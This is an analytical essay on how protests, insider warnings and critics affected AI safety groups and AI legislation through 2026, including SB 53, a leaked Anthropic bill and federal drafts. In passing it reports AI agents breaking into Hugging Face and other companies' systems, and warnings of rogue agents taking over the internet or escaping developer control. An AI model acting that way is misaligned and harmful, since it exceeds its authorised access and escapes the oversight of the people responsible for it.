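The findings on violence are the most puzzling. Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that moderates are more likely to lose when radicals use violence, yet moderates gained in the British experiment when SuperGreens injured a guard. Participants in that experiment could see who had done what. After a real attack, the public may not know which group was responsible, opponents can blame the whole movement, and the police may act against all of it.

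Together, these results suggest that a nonviolent blockade usually has little effect on the public standing of a separate moderate group, and may improve it slightly. The results are less reassuring for moderates when the blockaders are their former colleagues or when a hostile press covers the protest.

### Why public approval is a poor guide to a legislator's trust

Participants in these experiments said whether they supported a group, felt similar to its members or would sign its petition. A group can become more popular and still fail to satisfy a legislator who is deciding whether to rely on its adviser. He wants to know, for example, whether her facts will hold up in a hostile hearing, whether she will keep a draft bill confidential, and whether an opponent could use her associates to embarrass him.

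Legislators also care more about their own voters than about the national average. Suppose that a blockade raises support for a moderate AI safety group by 4 points among left-leaning voters and lowers it by 2 among right-leaning ones. In a country divided equally between them, the group gains:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = +1 point

But in a district where 70% of voters lean right, the result is:

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 points

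A pollster would report a national gain, but that district's representative would have slightly more reason to avoid the group. Organisations that need votes from both parties can't offset a loss of support in one by becoming more popular with the other. The representative may also care most about the few voters who feel strongly enough to change their vote, and an average doesn't show what those voters think.

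Trust can also depend on very few people. If a committee chair's chief adviser decides that a policy institute is too close to protesters who chain doors shut, the institute may lose its meetings, even if a survey of 1,415 people shows that it is more popular than ever. But an adviser who knows the institute well may be less likely than the public to blame it for the blockade.

In an experiment described by Climate Emergency Fund, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians fictional news stories about protests. The politicians moved closer to the protesters' position, whatever their own politics, and they moved most when the protest was large and its message united. A movement whose members publicly disagree about whether to regulate AI or ban it may therefore be less persuasive. But the experiment measured politicians' views on an issue, not whether they would trust an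 organisation that worked on it.

The fund also cites research by Doug McAdam and Yang Su on the Vietnam War. Large demonstrations led Congress to vote on the war more often, but did not make the results more favourable to peace. Disruptive protests, which often involved violence or property damage, led to fewer votes, but those votes showed more support for peace. These protests could have changed how members voted without making anyone trust the peace movement's lobbyists, since legislators sometimes give way to people they dislike.

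Public opinion matters more to some AI safety groups than to others. A rise of a few percentage points in public support would help PauseAI find volunteers but would do little for an evaluator that needs access to a company's models.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI protests help or harm moderate AI safety groups. The closest study is a survey experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. If voters' views of AI still depend little on their party, the German split between left and right may not apply to AI yet. But most people know less about AI safety groups than about Friends of the Earth, so they may find it harder to tell AI safety groups apart.

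Researchers could easily adapt the existing method. They could show some legislative staff a news report about a blockade at an AI company and others a report about a peaceful march there, wait two weeks, and then send all of them the same briefing from a moderate policy institute. They could then ask whether the staff believed the briefing and would agree to a meeting, rather than whether the staff liked the institute.

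## Have independent critics changed AI laws and company commitments?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what governments and AI companies have done since 2023. Independent critics have had one clear success, when Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a bill it was circulating in Congress. In other cases, legislators and companies have adopted some of what critics wanted, but they also had other reasons to act, including more capable models and a serious security breach.

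### What insiders won in 2023 and 2024

Early advocates of influencing AI policy from the inside worked in a friendly political climate. In 2023 OpenAI itself was calling for governments to license powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The same year, the EU was hurrying to add generative models to its AI Act.

Outsiders also helped create that climate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. President Biden's executive order and the first international AI safety summit followed that autumn. The letter may have contributed to both, but ChatGPT had alarmed officials as well as the letter's writers, so the order of events is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

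Biden's executive order made companies report the results of safety tests on their largest models to the government until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. CSIS adds that the federal government has since opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and that international meetings have turned from safety to investment and adoption. Only a very large movement could have protected the order, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal it and few people had based their votes on AI.

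### Did SB 1047 make SB 53 possible?

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with the support of several advocacy groups, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

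Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. He asked a group of experts to suggest something better, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
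| Legal duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

This looks like a contrast effect, but no radical flank was involved, because the same senator made both proposals, much as a seller might name a high price before accepting a lower one. Some of the companies' behaviour is consistent with a contrast effect. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the rest of the industry fought it less fiercely than it had fought SB 1047.

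The companies also had little left to oppose in SB 53, because it mostly required what they had already agreed to do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks. Newsom could also point to his experts' report. Those two facts would explain why he signed the bill even if SB 1047 had never existed.

New York provides a partial comparison. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining changes that brought it close to SB 53. In this case, having a weaker law in place made it harder to enact a stronger one.

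SB 53 has influenced federal proposals in the same way. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. According to ArcaMax, a federal draft from June 2026 would have required these frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53. Some advocates accepted SB 53 as a first step, but legislators may treat it as the normal level of regulation.

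SB 1047 probably did mobilise opponents. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill and later helped fund Leading the Future, the industry's political network, which chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. But state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, so the industry had many other reasons to organise.

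### The Senate vote on state AI laws

SB 53 nearly became unenforceable before Newsom could sign it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate and needed only a simple majority, so they could lose three votes and still pass the moratorium with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

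Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for musicians' rights to their own voices. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the measure, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

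Leicht (2025), in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits the moratorium's defeat to popular support for AI regulation, which reached senators through Blackburn and Steve Bannon. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its contribution "paled dramatically in comparison" to Bannon's.

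Leicht was arguing against building a popular movement, and his account is a judgement rather than a measurement. Still, it is plausible, because a few Republicans could decide the outcome and they had far more to fear from Bannon's audience than from PauseAI's volunteers. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups also objected, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote against the moratorium in *The New York Times*.

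Bannon was independent in that he had nothing to lose with AI companies. He mattered because Republican senators cared what his listeners thought. A campaigner with the same freedom to speak but no such audience can't threaten senators in the same way.

### The return of preemption

The moratorium's supporters kept trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules with preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. The preemption would have lasted three years and covered state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

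Policy organisations made some of the most precise objections. ArcaMax reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for taking loss of control seriously but said it did not justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

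By December, the leading House bill left stronger state laws in force, but it is hard to credit any one group for that. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labour groups among the draft's opponents. The Democrats also won the midterm elections in November, so they were about to control Congress and had less reason to trade away state laws.

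### The leaked Anthropic bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after speaking to three people with knowledge of the effort. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

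Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they tested, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, that bill required independent audits and transparency reports. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

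Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a few congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as legislation, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that hands legislators a bill is telling them what it is asking for. But Anthropic admitted that the wording that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

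This is good evidence that critics changed something. Anthropic made its promise within four days of the leak, and the change answered one of the critics' main objections. But the promise covered only one part of the bill, and a more precise clause could still override some state laws.

Amodei went further six weeks later in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to do more in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage.

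| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| What it could block | Release or use | Release, and training or use inside the company |
| Who would test models | Registered evaluators | Government agencies or licensed organisations, plus evaluators working inside companies |
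| State laws | Some overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

The critics did not cause all of this change. Amodei had already called for evaluators inside companies in September, before the leak, which supports Cimino's claim that the draft was incomplete. Preemption had also become less likely after the midterms, so Anthropic gave up less by opposing it. An essay also does not bind the company's lobbyists, who may still present a milder position to legislators.

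Critics had unusual power over Anthropic because the company benefits from its reputation for safety. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice at the company. A recruit who reads that Anthropic is weakening safety law may go elsewhere, so a few well-informed writers could threaten the company without changing public opinion. Players in the experiment by Baron and colleagues went easier on the firm with the better record, but Anthropic's better record seems to have made critics angrier, perhaps because they felt the company had broken a promise.

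Independent critics also needed the leak, because they could not object to a bill they had not seen. Before the leak, the people who knew about the draft were mostly those Anthropic had trusted with it.

### What campaigners wanted and what Congress drafted

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". None of these proposals had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

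By early December, legislators had put forward three more detailed plans. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The three representatives had released an outline on 19 November, which Jacobs's office called bipartisan because Maloy is a Republican (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

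| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, including before a company uses it internally |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
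| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |
| Republican sponsor | Not on the revised version | No | One |

None of these would give MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI what they want most. They would bind American companies, but they would not ban superintelligence or create an international treaty. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, limit the growth of AI capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to prohibit fully automated AI research. In practice, the Act could resemble the rules in PauseAI's proposed treaty, except that officials would decide how much assurance of safety to require.

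Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For comparison, Amodei had warned in September that within six to twelve months a group of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Campaigners had still become more central to the debate. In October, advocates presented the FRONTIER Act as the strong bill and Anthropic's as weak by comparison. Seven weeks later, the revised FRONTIER Act was the least demanding of three serious proposals. Policy organisations could benefit from this shift. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A cautious legislator may see his preferred approach as safer when the alternatives are licensing and government evaluators.

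Whether campaigners caused the shift is less clear. Bullock dates it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He found the change most noticeable among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks and were probably not listening to PauseAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their own AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026).

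Some of the strongest ideas also came from inside the industry. OpenAI had argued for licensing in 2023, and Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. An open letter demanded limits on the speed of progress in 2023, though Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Amodei took up the phrase in September, and a bill with limits on growth followed.

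That resembles how "stranded assets" entered the financial press after the divestment campaign. In both cases, people with more standing restated a demand in milder terms. But the employees said they were worried because AI might soon automate AI research, which they could see happening at work without reading an old open letter. The campaigners of 2023 may have made the demand earlier without influencing the employees.

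### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay was voluntary, and campaigners had been demanding for years that AI companies slow down.

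Delaying the training run probably postponed dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project forecast a median postponement of two to three days, or about one day for every seventeen days of delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods while the training run waits.

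Another of Anthropic's promises could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. The same forecasters expect that keeping this promise while AI research became automated would delay full automation by about two weeks. They expect a delay of about two months if the wait were 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends requiring by law. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop.

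RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that the package also included moving a significant number of Anthropic researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. A forecast of the training delay alone would miss any benefit from this reassignment.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He had explained his wider change of mind in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. His description of the agents linked to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If his account is right, the outsiders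 who influenced him most were investigators with evidence he could check.

Amodei had a reason to leave critics out of the story, since a chief executive looks more responsible acting on principle than giving in. The September essay appeared within days of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of acting irresponsibly, as paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. The delay followed the backlash over the leaked bill. But Amodei rejected the boldest critics' call for a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and neither Häggström nor the AI Futures Project was satisfied with what he offered instead.

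Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news could have moved the price, but if the delay cost Anthropic little, it can be explained without much outside pressure. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. An extension would cost much more if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

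## Have protests and public warnings helped or hurt the standing of AI safety groups?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

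According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

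Hubinger and Marks, who still had jobs to lose, spoke after Coxon did. This fits the idea that an independent actor can make it safer for constrained ones to speak. But more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed the July letter on pacing, so speaking up may have been fairly safe before then.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). They had 169 million views by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September, so nearly all of them came in the first five days. Polling is a better measure, because one person can account for several views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that the salience of AI had risen more in a week than in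 the past year. Amodei's essay came out at about the same time and probably contributed to the rise.

### Why did an insider's warning travel so far?

Campaigners had been giving much the same warning for years, but Coxon had worked on the systems himself and had given up money to leave. He said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though.

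Wynd Kaufmyn also suffered for her warning, by going to jail. But few people needed her sacrifice to convince them that she wasn't trying to make OpenAI look powerful. Many people do suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound impressive, and Coxon's lost shares were evidence against that suspicion.

The earlier example of a legislator and his advisers shows how much the messenger can matter. Each warning multiplies the odds of high risk by 1/b, where b is the share of such people who would warn him whatever the evidence. If he thinks b is 10% for company researchers, one warning multiplies the odds by 10. If he thinks b is 90% for protesters, one warning multiplies the odds by only 1.11. To have the same effect as one researcher, he would need to hear from 22 protesters:

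(1/0.9)²² ≈ 10

People on a march have often read the same books and listened to the same speakers, so they may not have reached their conclusion separately. A crowd of a thousand may therefore give an observer little more evidence for that conclusion than a single protester could.

Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company as Coxon and saw much of the same evidence, so they were not independent of him either. But they could confirm his main factual claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that it would. After that week, a legislator could therefore be confident that many insiders were frightened, but would still have to decide whether they were right.

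Being an insider was not enough on its own to draw this much attention. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as those of Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. That would give Leike about six million views. Leike was more senior than Coxon, but he resigned before AI models had broken into real companies' computers. Coxon resigned a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted to such incidents, and left a company that had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind.

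### The backlash

Hostile posts about AI safety groups increased almost immediately. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of AI safety. Other posts tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had circulated for some time before the resignation, and each spiked after it.

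Many of the accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. But Johnston also found that critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that has fought OpenAI, so he is not a neutral observer. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data can't show how large a share of the public reaction was hostile. A spike after a huge news story also doesn't prove coordination. He thinks the campaign is working "in many ways", but he measured posts and did not measure whether any group lost support.

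Some facts also supported the critics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that some people in AI safety were trying to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation, partly through sponsored social media. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread this message and that they deserve scrutiny, but he complains that their accusers are doing the same thing.

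METR was a target even though it had not taken part in public resignations or door-chaining protests. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry. It criticised METR on two grounds unrelated to the quality of METR's tests: its chief executive had once advocated open borders, and it worked with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

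This looks like assimilation, but Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably drew the attackers to METR, because Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. If so, METR's opponents attacked it because it was about to gain power, and it would have faced much the same attacks even if Coxon had resigned quietly.

Amodei asked for evaluators again in November despite the attacks. The effect on the White House is harder to judge. It shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". An adviser with ties to effective altruism could reasonably expect a less friendly reception there. Yet in October a new body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting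 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Officials may have acted on some of the warnings while rejecting the people who made them.

Not everyone treated the field as a single group. Five days after the "blob" article, NPR published McQue (2026), *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide that presented the debate as a range of competing voices instead of two sides. The guide helped listeners who wanted to tell METR from Stop AI.

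### Protest after the OpenAI lockdown

Protesters have had less reach than Coxon, and they carry a greater risk that one person's behaviour will discredit everyone else. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist described as a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported at the time that Stop AI and PauseAI had both issued statements condemning violence.

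Any damage the episode did to PauseAI was not visible three months later, when the group held its conference inside the European Parliament. At the end of that February, it also marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Neither event shows how officials in California reacted, since the invitation to Brussels may have predated the lockdown and few Londoners had probably heard of Stop AI.

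Later marches were about as large or larger. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds marched to Downing Street on 5 December. Mills does not say who counted the 1,000, so the figure is rough.

Some of the marchers in February feared extinction, while others carried signs about stolen artwork or talked about the water that data centres use. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads, helped organise the December march. A broad coalition can draw more protesters, but moderates then have to answer for more allies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would fill up with people who misunderstood the problem. PauseAI's American branch welcomes anyone who supports its proposals,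 but Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, wants to avoid "at all costs" the party divisions that hampered climate campaigners.

Protests in San Francisco have been more confrontational. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested at least four for blocking the doors, including Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

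Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop "recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Callender also demanded that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and that every product carry a message headed "AI might kill everyone". TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment for Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026).

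On the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. The strike probably did not cause the delay, since a company does not usually reschedule its largest project within a week in response to one person's fast. Callender did not treat the delay as a victory either, and was still fasting on 2 December, as Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

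Earlier hunger strikes had similar results. In September 2025, Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days while others fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The press covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026). Their main effect may have been on the protesters. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted in London for a week, later helped organise a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism quotes him calling it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history".

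None of this coverage describes a policy organisation losing a meeting or a grant because of a march, blockade or hunger strike. This is only weak evidence that protests did no such harm, because a group has little reason to announce that a senator's office has stopped replying, and often wouldn't know why.

### Violence in 2026

Sam Altman's home was attacked twice within days in April 2026. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson over one of the attacks, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers had found a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

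*AI populism's warning shots*, from jasmi.news, reports that most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks. The reaction on Instagram was different. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that anger at AI executives is more widespread than people in AI safety realise, and that carefully hedged demands for a conditional pause do little to channel it. In Indiana that month, someone fired at the home of a local councillor who had approved a data centre and left a note opposing such projects. The note was not about extinction, but an opponent of regulation could easily cite both incidents in the same speech.

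The FRONTIER Act followed three months after the attacks, so if legislators blamed policy organisations for them, they did not show it in their bills. But the alarm over Mythos began in the same month as the attacks and could have hidden a modest loss of goodwill.

The effect on the companies is clearer. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In response, executives at large and small technology companies are reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. If they become less willing to discuss the dangers of AI in public, advocates will lose some of their best evidence, since the industry can't easily dismiss a warning from a chief executive.

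Companies may also start to watch their critics more closely. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September on a system for following anti-AI activism. A company that has received death threats has good reason to watch for more. But an evaluator who needs access to its models might now hesitate to join even a lawful march, and the violence would then have harmed someone who had nothing to do with it.

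### Attacks on the field's money

Opponents have also tried to discredit the whole field by pointing to its donors. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing Washington to focus on speculative catastrophes and to adopt rules that would suit the leading AI companies.

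The fellows were about as constrained as advocates can be, since they worked for the officials they hoped to inform. Yet Horizon continued to place fellows after the story appeared. President Biden signed his executive order on AI later the same month, but officials had largely written it before the story came out, so the signing shows only that the story didn't make them drop it. The story may have had a longer effect by supplying an argument to critics, who made the same charge in 2025 and 2026, that a few rich donors were backing people who claimed to be independent.

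Two of those critics were David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. In October 2025, both suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them.

Kwon was defending subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, that OpenAI had sent to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether he was funding them. One subpoena went to Encode, a youth-led group that was sponsoring SB 53 in California. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about the bill.

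Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode had supported, in September 2025, weeks after the subpoena arrived. The Midas Project, Johnston's watchdog, seems to have suffered more. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. A watchdog has little access to lose, but it can't easily publish accusations against a rich company without insurance. The dispute also hurt OpenAI, because Joshua Achiam, one of its senior staff, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

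Donors do not appear to have abandoned AI safety. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), political committees that support AI safety or a more populist opposition to the industry had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by 6 November 2026, while committees on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million. Hashim and Irwin note that Leading the Future, which had once looked unbeatable, reported no new donations between July and September. However, election money does not fund policy institutes, and a small group could still lose its only funder even as the field's total funding grows.

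### Public opinion in 2026

In 2026 the public was sympathetic to AI safety but did not rank it very highly as a priority. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that the share of Americans naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, but only to 16%. In a poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. A week after Coxon's resignation, *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they would put safety or innovation first.

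| Source | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boudreau, September | Their policy priorities | 16% named AI |
| Gold, September | The speed of AI development | Half said too fast |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, November | AI and data centres as a reason for their vote | 56% said a crucial or major factor |

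The 16% figure is a better guide to how much pressure a legislator feels than the preference for safety over innovation, because naming AI as a priority means leaving out something else, such as the cost of living. Safety was preferred by 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, so those who call AI safety a left-wing cause had not yet persuaded most Republican voters to put innovation first, although the backlash was only about a week old.

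No study isolates the effect of protest on any of these figures. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Americans heard about Mythos, the attacks on Altman, the Hugging Face breach and plans for data centres near their homes, as well as marches and Coxon's posts. The Blue Rose result comes closest to measuring the effect of one warning, because the change was sudden. A march of a few hundred people does not produce such a visible change in a national poll, whether it helps or hurts.

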